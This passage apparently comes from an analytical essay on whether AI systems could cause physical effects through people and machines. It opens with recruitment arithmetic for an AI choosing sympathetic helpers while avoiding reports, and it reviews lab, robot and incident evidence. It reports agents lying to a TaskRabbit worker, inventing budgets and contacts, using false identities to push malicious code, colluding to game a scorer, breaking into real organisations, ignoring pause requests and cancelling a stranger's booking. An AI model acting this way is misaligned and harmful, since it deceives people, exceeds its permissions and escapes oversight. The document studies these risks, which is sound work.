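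Finding those people without attracting attention would be harder. If one person in 2,300 were willing, a system that asked people at random would get about 2,300 refusals for each recruit. If one refusal in twenty led to a report, as in the earlier example, there would be about 115 reports per recruit. The recruits would also need the right jobs. If only one adult in a thousand could get into a suitable laboratory, and those people were no more willing than anyone else, one adult in 2.3 million would be a suitable recruit.

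A system would have reason to choose whom it asks, though. Many people tell chatbots about their debts, grudges and political views, and some are strongly attached to a particular model. If a system used this information to find people who were a hundred times more likely to agree, it would need to approach about 23 people for each recruit and could expect roughly one of them to report it. It could also begin with harmless requests and drop anyone who hesitated.

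The petition results give some support to this approach, since most of the extra signatures came from people who were already sympathetic. The finding that personal information barely helps an AI persuade someone offers only limited reassurance, because choosing whom to approach is a different skill from choosing what to tell them. The trials paired people with persuaders at random, so they could not measure how well an AI would pick its own recruits.

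## Experiments on AI guiding human hands and machines

A person who agrees to help an AI system may still be unable to do the job, even with good instructions, because much manual work depends on tacit skill, or know-how that is hard to put into words. A roofer can feel whether a tile is sitting properly but would struggle to teach this over the phone. Researchers have tested what AI can achieve when it doesn't have to persuade anyone, using willing beginners, robots and automated laboratories.

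### Beginners in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind, held in a Massachusetts biology laboratory in the summer of 2025. For eight weeks, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked on a set of practical tasks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the newest language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without any AI tools.

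Participants worked alone and could try each task as often as they liked. The researchers told them only what to achieve, so they had to find a method themselves and pick materials from a stock list that included irrelevant ones. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous questions, so those filters can't explain the results. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

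Before the trial, the researchers chose a primary endpoint, the one result that would answer their main question. Choosing it in advance matters because a trial that measures twenty things will probably show a "significant" difference in at least one of them by chance. The primary endpoint was completing all three core tasks, which four people in the AI group did (5.2 per cent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent).

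Only nine people finished, which is too few to show whether AI helped or hindered. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher success rate. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the internet group, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The results are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group would finish. Because so few did, a trial would need roughly 300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a true doubling.

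The researchers then used a statistical model to pool the results from all the tasks. They estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true value lies in that range. The range runs from some harm to considerable help, with about an 85 per cent probability that AI helped at least a little. The researchers devised this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less trust than a planned one. It still makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models made beginners as much as five times as likely to succeed.

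AI seems to have helped people get started. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group got that far. In one core task, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, and the AI group took about six days less. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, calls the overall pattern a positive trend, although it was not statistically significant.

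### Unskilled hands or bad advice

Poor manual skill doesn't quite explain the low completion rate. Experts had expected one of the core tasks to be hard because it relies on tacit skill, including keeping everything sterile and judging samples by eye, but more than half the participants completed it, even without AI.

Another core task required participants to know exactly which materials to combine, and the models often gave wrong answers. Participants with AI ordered their first materials sooner than those without it but were no more likely to order the right ones. An experienced scientist might have noticed mistakes that a beginner can't recognize.

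Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe. The AI group could send the models photographs of their work, but 40 per cent never did. Those who used the models most did no better on the only task that enough people completed to test this. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to think AI was less helpful, while the other group became more convinced that it would have helped them.

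AI helps beginners much more when the whole task is on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners with AI outperformed beginners without it on seven of eight sets of biology tasks. They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models often scored higher on their own than with a beginner's help.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, reported a similar benefit for written work in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. The odds of writing a workable plan for a difficult experiment were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with AI as for those with only the internet. The share of people who succeeded rose by a smaller factor. If 20 per cent had succeeded without AI, for example, about 54 per cent would have succeeded with it. This result covers only writing a plan, not carrying it out.

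AISI has made a stronger claim about practical work. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes its statement that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks when given access to an LLM". This doesn't strictly contradict the American trial, since some of those novices also succeeded, with and without AI. But AISI's report gives no figure for how many more novices succeed with AI, which is the important question.

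### What the trial leaves open

Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, and split the work into separate tasks. This made the job easier than it would be for someone starting from nothing, who would have to obtain all those things and put the steps together. But participants could use the laboratory for only four hours a day and could not study at home or ask anyone for help, which made the job harder.

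The models are also out of date. One of the trial's organisers, writing for the AI-testing organisation METR (2026), points out that four new leading models came out during the trial. He suggests holding such trials about twice a year. The cost, $1.9 million, is less of an obstacle than finding people who can run them. Nobody seems to have published a repeat with 2026 models.

The trial also provides little evidence about skilled helpers. Someone with the manual skill can ask an AI better questions, judge its advice and ignore the bad parts. They also have less to gain from basic instructions, so AI might increase their success rate by more or less than it would a beginner's. The organiser thinks trials with teams of experts are essential, but harder to design, because researchers would have to decide what counts as success in work nobody has done before.

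### Teaching a robot dog to fetch

Robots might make the human helper's hands unnecessary. In August 2025 Anthropic divided eight of its employees, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked each team to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude, the company's AI model.

According to Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), the team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, while the team without Claude completed six. On the tasks both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its main advantage was in connecting a computer to the robot and its sensors. The other team believed a false claim it had read online, gave up on the easiest method, and needed a hint from the organisers.

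The team using Claude still made physical mistakes. They told the robot to walk forward at one metre per second for five seconds, forgetting that the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser grabbed the robot just in time. They also trained the robot to recognise their green ball, and then put the ball on green artificial grass.

The experiment had only two teams and lasted one day, so it is weak evidence about the exact size of the advantage. The participants used Claude every day at work, so the team that lost access to it may have struggled more than people who had never relied on it.

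Ten months later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) reported a second round, also under the title *Project Fetch*. This time a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, worked without a team. A researcher plugged in a laptop, typed the first instruction and approved the model's commands, but gave no technical help. The model made three attempts at each task, and the table shows its average times.

| | Four tasks that both teams had finished | Those four and detecting the ball |
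|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude, 2025 | 361 minutes | did not finish |
| Team with Claude, 2025 | 181 minutes | 264 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone, 2026 | about 10 minutes | about 12 minutes |

In 2025 the researchers also let the model of that time try on its own, but it failed even to connect to the robot. Ilie and colleagues say the improvement since then did not come from any special effort to make Claude better at robotics.

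The tasks in the table are all mostly programming, but Claude still could not get the robot to bring the ball back. It moved the robot behind the ball and knocked it roughly the right way, but with poor control. People using a handheld controller had managed this after some practice by watching where the ball rolled and correcting each push, much as the pinball player does after every collision. The obstacle may not last long, because a researcher with more robotics experience did write a program that fetched the ball, and Ilie and colleagues think current models could too with more time and better supporting software.

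### Passing the butter

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could run household errands with a small wheeled robot at the company Andon Labs. The robot had a camera, a laser scanner and a map. The language model chose from simple commands, such as driving to a point, taking a photograph or sending someone a message. The robot's software controlled the wheels, so the test measured the model's decisions and required almost no dexterity.

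Each of the six models attempted each task five times. Three people who did not already know the building did the same tasks by remote control, seeing only what the robot's sensors showed.

| Task | Best score by any model | Human operators |
|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which one holds the butter | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved, and ask where they are | 0% | 100% |
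| Wait until the recipient confirms taking the butter | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 60% | 100% |
| Do the whole delivery | 40% | 100% |

The best model overall, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 40 per cent, and the people averaged 95 per cent. The samples are small, so a single run changes a model's score on a task by 20 points, and the human score of 67 per cent came from one of the three operators leaving too early. Sharrock and colleagues attribute the 60 per cent for route planning to luck, because the models kept choosing points in a straight line through walls and the robot drifted round the corner by accident.

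Many of the failures were ordinary mistakes. One model reported that the butter had arrived and drove off six seconds later, before anyone could have picked it up. Another turned back and forth to get a better view of a bag, lost its bearings and ended the attempt. Once, a model drove closer to some stairs to photograph them as a warning to people, and went over the edge. A version of Gemini that Google had trained for robots scored 27 per cent, lower than the general version.

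The human operators had the same robot, map and commands, so the robot's body can't explain the gap. Better decisions alone would have closed it, which suggests that cleverer models could fix much of the trouble. All six models date from 2025 and have successors. The test provides little evidence about jobs that need fingers.

### A laboratory that takes orders from software

Companies have also built laboratories in which machines do most of the handling. OpenAI connected its GPT-5 model to one in Boston, owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, to find a cheaper way to make proteins in a liquid mixture instead of in living cells. GPT-5 proposed recipes, robots mixed them in plates with 384 tiny wells, and instruments measured how much of a glowing test protein each well produced. GPT-5 then used the results to propose the next batch.

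After six rounds over six months, the best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, about 40 per cent less than the previous record of $698, published by another team. Smith, Wong and colleagues report testing 29,527 different recipes on 480 plates in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, but OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives totals of more than 36,000 recipes and 580 plates.

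People still prepared the ingredients, loaded and unloaded the machines, and solved problems that would have ruined the experiment. In the first round, wells with the same recipe gave very different results, which GPT-5 pointed out in its notes. Ginkgo's staff tested the ingredients by hand, diluted some so that the machines could measure them accurately, and changed others that were forming solids. The typical variation between identical wells fell from over 40 per cent to 17 per cent.

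The staff also bought ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested. After the third round, they improved two of the main components themselves and gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools and the paper that described the previous record. Costs then fell sharply. Because these changes came at about the same time, it's hard to say how much GPT-5 contributed to the improvement. It deserves some credit because it had proposed several of the previous record-holders' key ingredients before it saw their paper.

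OpenAI acknowledges that the work covered only one protein and one production method, and that it needed experienced operators. Six rounds in six months isn't very fast, but the system made up for this by testing thousands of recipes in each round. This is a good approach when experiments are slow but each one is small and cheap.

Few companies seem to have got this far. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* cites a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders, in which 54 per cent saw AI delivering value in regulatory paperwork and 1 per cent saw this in hands-on laboratory work. But access to automated laboratories is becoming easier. In March 2026 Ginkgo opened a service that lets scientists describe an experiment in plain language and immediately get a price for its machines to run it.

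### Why some set-ups worked better

AI did best where people had already standardized the physical work and put it under software control. In Ginkgo's laboratory, every well was the same size and every machine accepted exact commands. A program also checked each of GPT-5's designs before any liquid moved and rejected those the machines could not carry out. The beginners' laboratory had no such check, so a model's mistake could waste a week.

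GPT-5 also got better feedback. It received a measurement for every well, whereas the models in the beginners' trial mostly had to rely on what participants typed. Someone who doesn't know that a sample should look clear won't mention that it looks cloudy. A camera on the helper's head might partly solve this problem, and Hong and colleagues suggest augmented reality, which displays instructions over the wearer's view of the bench.

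Somebody has to build standard equipment for each kind of job. A machine that fills 384 wells can't repair a leaking roof or its own broken pump. An AI that relied on such equipment could do only the jobs that someone had thought worth automating, unless it could design and build new machines.

### Whether the bottleneck will last

This evidence can be read as showing that physical work will remain a bottleneck for a long time. According to METR, an OpenAI model had outperformed 94 per cent of specialists on troubleshooting questions in their own fields before the beginners' trial began. If beginners lacked only knowledge, such models should have made a large difference. Controlling a moving ball and noticing that someone has left the room also proved harder than writing code, and even the automated laboratory needed experienced staff.

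The other reading is that the bottleneck shrinks with each new model. The robot-dog tests support this most clearly, because one model could not connect to the robot and another, less than a year later, did so in minutes. In the beginners' trial, the models gave wrong advice about materials because they lacked knowledge, and knowledge is what AI companies have been best at improving. On this view, the trial mainly shows how good the models were in the summer of 2025.

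A repeat of the trial with newer models would help to decide between the two. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the original result, including specialist scientists and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The median prediction was that 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the true figure. After learning the result, they expected 7 per cent in a repeat in 2026 and 11 per cent in 2030. These later forecasts are evidence for a lasting bottleneck, but the forecasters had just greatly overestimated the original result and may have overcorrected. Parry and colleagues note that AI's scores on written tests have often risen faster than forecasters expected.

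Each reading is probably right about different parts of the work. Errors in advice and programming are disappearing quickly, but fine physical control is improving more slowly, and some waiting will remain no matter how good the models get. The robot-dog results also extend more easily to other off-the-shelf machines with published instructions than to a workbench full of unlabelled bottles.

A superintelligence with money might hire skilled people instead of relying on unskilled ones, though a technician skilled enough to do a dangerous job well is also more likely than a beginner to recognise its purpose. The machines in a rented automated laboratory don't check what an order is for, but the company that owns them receives every order in writing and can review it before they start.

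## What deployed AI agents have got people and computers to do

AI systems have also affected people and computers outside controlled experiments, sometimes by accident. Yudkowsky and Soares mention three such cases in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The more serious cases date from 2026, when agents escaped from tests and broke into the computers of real organisations.

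Four questions help to judge how much a case says about indirect influence:

- Did the AI system choose its outputs in order to produce the effect?
- Did the effect last?
- Was it physical, or did it stay inside computers?
- Did it go undetected by anyone who could have stopped it?

A system trying to overpower humanity would need to cause the lasting physical effects it intended, and to avoid detection until it was too strong to stop.

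### The parade nobody had organised

On 31 October 2024, thousands of people gathered in central Dublin for a Halloween parade that did not exist. *Thousands go to fake AI-invented Dublin Halloween parade* (Walfisz, 2024) reports that a website hosted in Pakistan had announced a route from Parnell Square to Temple Bar and named a Galway arts company as the organiser. The announcement spread on TikTok and Instagram. Nukta reports that the crowd disrupted the trams until police stepped in and said that no parade was scheduled.

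The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* credits this to a language model that drew hundreds of people "without even trying". That understates the crowd and probably overstates the model's part. The Irish Post quotes the website's owner as saying that AI did 10 or 20 per cent of the work. TweakTown's *AI fools thousands of people to show up* reports that he blamed a member of staff for posting the previous year's event notice by mistake. The owner had reasons to play down the AI, and IrishCentral found that the site's photographs of its writers looked AI-generated. But even if a model wrote every word, people ran the site and other people passed the news on, and a printed listing with the wrong year could have drawn the same crowd.

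The case shows that text can get thousands of people to turn up when it offers something they already want and they only have to walk into town. Nothing suggests that any AI system was trying to gather a crowd.

### A story in the park

The agents behind the storytelling event did mean to bring people together. They were part of the AI Village, a project in which several language models each have a computer and internet access, and share a chat room that the public can join. In 2025 they chose the goal of writing a story and celebrating it with 100 people in person. On 18 June, 23 people came to the event in Dolores Park, San Francisco, according to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*.

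The agents wrote the story, made the slides and a sign-up form, and advertised the event on Twitter. They were much worse at finding a venue. In 26 days they sent eight emails to possible venues, and one they negotiated with cost $7,500. They had no money, though one agent, OpenAI's o3, had invented a budget. AI Digest's staff eventually told them to pick a park. o3 also invented a list of 93 contacts. The other agents spent four days looking for it, although people in the chat room repeatedly told them it had never existed.

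Staff supplied someone to film the event, and Larissa Schiavo, who had volunteered by answering a tweet, read the story aloud. In *PRIMARY HOPE*, Schiavo says she was mostly curious, but also liked the idea of showing that people can respond kindly to a harmless request from an AI. She expected many others to ignore the request as spam. Most of the audience were people she knew or others interested in AI safety, and one attendee said they had flown in from Texas.

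So people came largely because AI agents had organised the event. A system that had to hide what it was could not have attracted people that way. The agents also tried to order a pizza for the audience but had no credit card. Some runners picnicking nearby happened to have three pizzas left over and gave them away.

These agents are now old, and in June 2026 AI Digest (2026) asked four newer ones to organise another event, this time at a proper venue, with Schiavo as an experienced assistant. Her help makes it harder to tell how much of such an event the agents could organise alone.

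### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model that many people found warm and flattering, with GPT-5. Users protested, and within days the company restored the old model for paying customers. Yudkowsky and Soares say that GPT-4o had not been trying to recruit many supporters, and ask what a clever system could do if it tried.

This question is better than the one about the parade because these users were attached to the AI system itself. Some had talked to it every day for months, far longer than the conversations in the persuasion trials. Such attachment could be one source of the lasting loyalty that some takeover scenarios depend on.

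But it was easy for users to ask a company to keep selling something they liked. They organised the protests themselves, and OpenAI kept the power to decide. Their loyalty kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months, until OpenAI removed it again in February 2026 despite more protests.

### Hiring people

The best-known case of an AI system recruiting a worker dates from 2023. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, the Alignment Research Center, whose testing team later became METR, tested whether the model could get help from people online. GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle.

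The testers had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for GPT-4, which could not do so itself, but GPT-4 came up with the lie. The case is therefore decent evidence that even in 2023 a model could deceive someone when asking for a small favour, but poor evidence that it could plan and run the whole job.

The website RentAHuman has since made the hiring much easier. Alexander Liteplo, a software engineer, launched it in early 2026 so that AI agents could find, book and pay people for physical jobs. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes some of the first offers, including $100 for holding up a sign in public that said an AI had paid for it, and $5 for photographs of things an AI might find fascinating.

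Many people have signed up to work for AI agents. Soon after its launch, RentAHuman claimed more than 81,000 workers and about 80 active agents, or about a thousand people for every agent, according to The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks*. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) found 303 active public listings on 20 February, when the site claimed 539,000 registered workers. The homepage advertised 12,049 jobs, but this figure apparently counted every worker's place in every listing the site had ever carried. Even by that count, there had been only one place for every 45 registered workers. By December, the site claimed more than 787,000 profiles.

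It is less clear how much of the hiring AI agents do. People can also post tasks on the site, and Qazinform's *AI now hires humans for physical world tasks* reports that people still seemed to be setting up many of them. Some jobs attracted several applicants but nobody completed them. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, audited 981 listings from 31 May, all but one on RentAHuman. Only some of the accounts behind these listings were labelled as agents or bots in the site's records.

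YeckehZaare focused mainly on the proof that workers had to supply, and checked each listing for 11 kinds of evidence. A distant employer needs such proof because it can't see the work, a problem Hoover and Cortés also had with their helpers. The audit covers only what the listings asked for, so it does not show whether the proof was any good or whether anyone did the job.

Andon Labs, which ran the butter-delivery test, has also let AI agents manage shops. In 2025 a version of Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock and set the prices, while Andon's staff filled the shelves. Customers talked it into discounts, and it lost money. In 2026 Andon opened a public shop in the city, where an agent called Luna hired tradespeople and recruited the staff. Andon signed the lease and was the staff's legal employer.

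Luna's workers could trust a promise of wages because a company backed it. A system acting without its developer's knowledge would lack that backing. On RentAHuman, a third party holds the money, which partly makes up for this.

### False identities in a software project

The cases so far were mostly open and fairly friendly, but in July 2026 AISI found that agents it was testing had tried to deceive strangers. It had been measuring how well seven models could break into simulated networks, and had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions that agents took against real people and organisations, outside the exercise, in 10 of the 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35.

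In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new name.

The agent also sent messages and files directly to people to get them or their AI tools to run harmful code. One person was suspicious of the code and opened it only in a secure environment. On 28 July, three days after the first of these actions, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test computer and ended all the runs within an hour. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

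This case fits what critics of the strong claim expect. One person refused, and the invented supporters didn't change that person's mind. But maintainers are used to checking code from strangers, and a shop assistant or a clerk might be less careful. AISI warns that in several cases only human vigilance prevented success, and only narrowly.

The agent may have thought the real people it deceived were part of the exercise. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. These facts matter more for judging what the agent was willing to do than for the dispute about power, since the false identities were equally convincing whatever the agent believed.

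### Seven hundred agents

The attack on Hugging Face, which Newport blames on OpenAI's carelessness, went much further. On 8 July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, with reduced safeguards, on 898 security puzzles, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Each agent was supposed to work alone, or at least without contact with agents on other puzzles, but some of the agents stuck on the unsolved puzzles found a way to leave messages for one another.

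METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they ran commands on dozens of the company's servers and obtained passwords and a limited amount of private data. METR's figures are approximate because the investigators had to rely heavily on AI tools to read the records, and they describe those tools as often unreliable.

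Here many of the intermediaries were other AI agents. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed parts of the work on. Nine of the 30 agents that METR picked at random had received work that led back to this coordinator. Other agents ended their own attempts at a puzzle to collect information for the group.

This is some evidence for Karnofsky's assumption that many AI systems would work together. Nobody had asked these agents to cooperate, and most had different puzzles to solve. But some agents got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. One stopped because attacking an outside company seemed unauthorised, and another then told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes.

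The agents were trying to get a passing score. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary with the same title that they most often joined the attack to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. OpenAI puts more weight on their search for ready-made solutions. Neither Greenblatt nor OpenAI suggests that the agents were seeking lasting control of Hugging Face. A Hugging Face employee quoted by Fortune (2026) thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

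The attack was also pointless. Most of the agents already had answers that would have passed, but they had read a paper about the puzzles and concluded that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers. OpenAI's version didn't check this. Hundreds of agents spent days on a problem that didn't exist because none of them knew this, and they could not have worked it out by thinking harder.

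Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July. By then, agents had also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen passwords and heard that Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack.

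An OpenAI team had seen earlier signs in late May, when agents left each other messages and used the internet without permission. But the people who dealt with a related breakdown in early July did not understand how serious this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs. Under the indirect-influence objection, every intermediary is a possible witness, but a witness helps only if someone understands what the witness saw and tells a person who can act on it.

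### Break-ins nobody noticed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own security tests. Across six of them, Claude had broken into three real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the instructions told Claude it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests. Claude mostly assumed the real computers were part of the exercise.

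The three models involved behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real:

| Model | What it did | When the target looked real |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Took passwords from a company and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data | Carried on in all four runs |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems | Persuaded itself that it was in a simulation |
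| An internal research model | Broke into a company's application after scanning about 9,000 targets | Stopped |

The website hosting the package automatically removed it after about an hour. Mythos 5 had put a lot of effort into publishing it. At one point it tried several ways of getting money to pay for a phone number. It could not raise even that small amount, although defenders of the strong claim often treat money as one of the easier things for an AI system to get.

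The earliest break-in took place in April, but Anthropic did not find it until late July, and the two organisations it was able to reach had not noticed anything. This gives little reason to rely on witnesses when the intermediaries are computers. A maintainer may wonder why three strangers are so keen on a change, but a server with a weak password lets in anyone who has the password, and the break-in can go unnoticed until somebody reads the record of it.

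Anthropic considers these cases closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' values. That reading fits the facts fairly well, since the models were carrying out an assigned task, though Anthropic has an obvious interest in it. Anthropic also admits that Mythos 5 went too far, whatever it believed.

### Cases since the summer

Further cases came to light in the autumn. *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (Carlson, 2026) mentions agents that accessed an Australian Medicare statistics service and a research organisation's private data during training or tests, and altered another organisation's database.

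On 20 October, about 40 agents run by the company Trajectory Labs began probing the live website of Epoch AI, a group that studies progress in AI. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian report based on other coverage, says they were looking for the answers to mathematics problems that did not exist. Trajectory Labs had deliberately made the task impossible and told the agents never to give up. Some of the agents pretended to be Epoch staff. Epoch noticed, set up a channel for the agents to message its employees, and received 487 messages in three hours. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this.

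An agent can also prepare a harmful act without carrying it out. In November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the agent never ran them, and OpenAI was not sure why it had written them.

Most of these agents were taking part in tests, but a smaller case comes from ordinary use. ITWeb's *AI risk moves from what agents can see* describes a software developer in Melbourne who asked his personal agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent replied that it already had, by cancelling a stranger's booking. He asked it to restore the booking, but it couldn't. The gym's software had carried out a valid command without checking whose booking it was.

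### Judging the cases

The table applies the four questions to the main cases. "Intended" means only that the system aimed at the effect, whether or not it believed the people and computers were real.

| Case | Intended | Lasting | Physical | Undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dublin parade | No | No | Yes | Until the crowd had gathered |
| Storytelling event | Yes | No | Yes | No, it was public |
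| Return of GPT-4o | Apparently not | About six months | No | No, it was public |
| CAPTCHA worker | Yes | No | Hardly | By the worker, not the testers |
| RentAHuman jobs | Sometimes | Rarely | Often | No, for public listings |
| Andon Labs' 2026 shop | Yes | While it stays open | Yes | No, it was public |
| AISI's test agents | Yes | No | No | For about three days |
| Hugging Face attack | Yes | Stolen data stays stolen | No | For days |
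| Anthropic's test agents | Yes | Stolen data stays stolen | No | For up to three months |
| Gym booking | Yes | The agent couldn't undo it | Slightly | Until the agent reported it |

Nearly all the physical effects were public and harmless, and almost all the hidden effects stayed inside computers. The gym booking came closest to being both physical and hidden, because a stranger lost a place in a class without knowing why. In none of these cases did an AI system secretly get people to do serious physical work over a long period, which most takeover scenarios require.

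The modest claim, that an AI can cause physical effects through intermediaries, was already well supported, and there is now much more evidence for it. AI agents have brought 23 people to a park and paid someone to hold a sign.

The evidence partly supports the middle claim. A capable organisation working remotely needs to run many jobs at once, and the agents at OpenAI did this for several days without anyone managing them. It needs to recruit and direct staff, which Andon's agent has done with a company's support. It also needs technical skill, which the break-ins show.

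AI agents still lack money, legal standing and trust of their own. The agents in the AI Village had no funds and Mythos 5 couldn't get any, while Luna relied on a lease and employment contracts that people had signed. The false identities at AISI did not convince the first person who looked closely. Nobody has publicly reported an agent that supplied all these things for itself and kept an organisation going for months. Not all of these obstacles require more intelligence to overcome, since a person could remove several of them in an afternoon by opening a bank account and registering a company.

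### The cases nobody hears about

The known cases are only those that somebody noticed and disclosed. If an agent had succeeded in deceiving a maintainer, the attempt might not appear in any report. The victims in the Anthropic case would presumably still know nothing if the company had not searched its own records. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants them to log such incidents systematically.

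Dull failures also go unreported, such as when everyone takes an agent's emails for spam or nobody answers its job offer. The public record therefore leaves out these failures as well as the most successful secret attempts, so we can't use it to work out how often agents succeed.

Searching complete records avoids much of this problem. Anthropic's search found break-ins in about one run in 23,500, whereas AISI found unsanctioned actions in about one in 12. The figures aren't directly comparable, partly because AISI gave all its agents internet access and counted failed attempts. But such a large difference suggests that what agents do depends heavily on what their developers give them access to.

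The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, studied everyday use of AI through more than 183,000 conversations that people had posted online. It identified 698 in which an AI system acted against its user's wishes or hid what it had done. ITWeb reports that the monthly number of such cases rose almost fivefold in five months, while online discussion of the subject rose only 1.7-fold, which makes it less likely that growing attention explains the whole increase. However, people are more likely to post a conversation when something odd happens in it, so 698 out of 183,000 is not the rate for ordinary conversations.

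The most alarming cases, at AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic, all happened during security tests in which the agents' task was to break into computers. The agents ran without some of the protections that customers' versions have, and Anthropic says those protections would have blocked what its models did. These cases are therefore weak evidence of how often a public chatbot would try to break into a company.

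Models are tested this way because it reveals more about what they can do. Developers also run their newest models under such conditions before anyone else can use them. A company that built a superintelligence would probably test it the same way, and would have to contain it during those tests without yet knowing what it could do.
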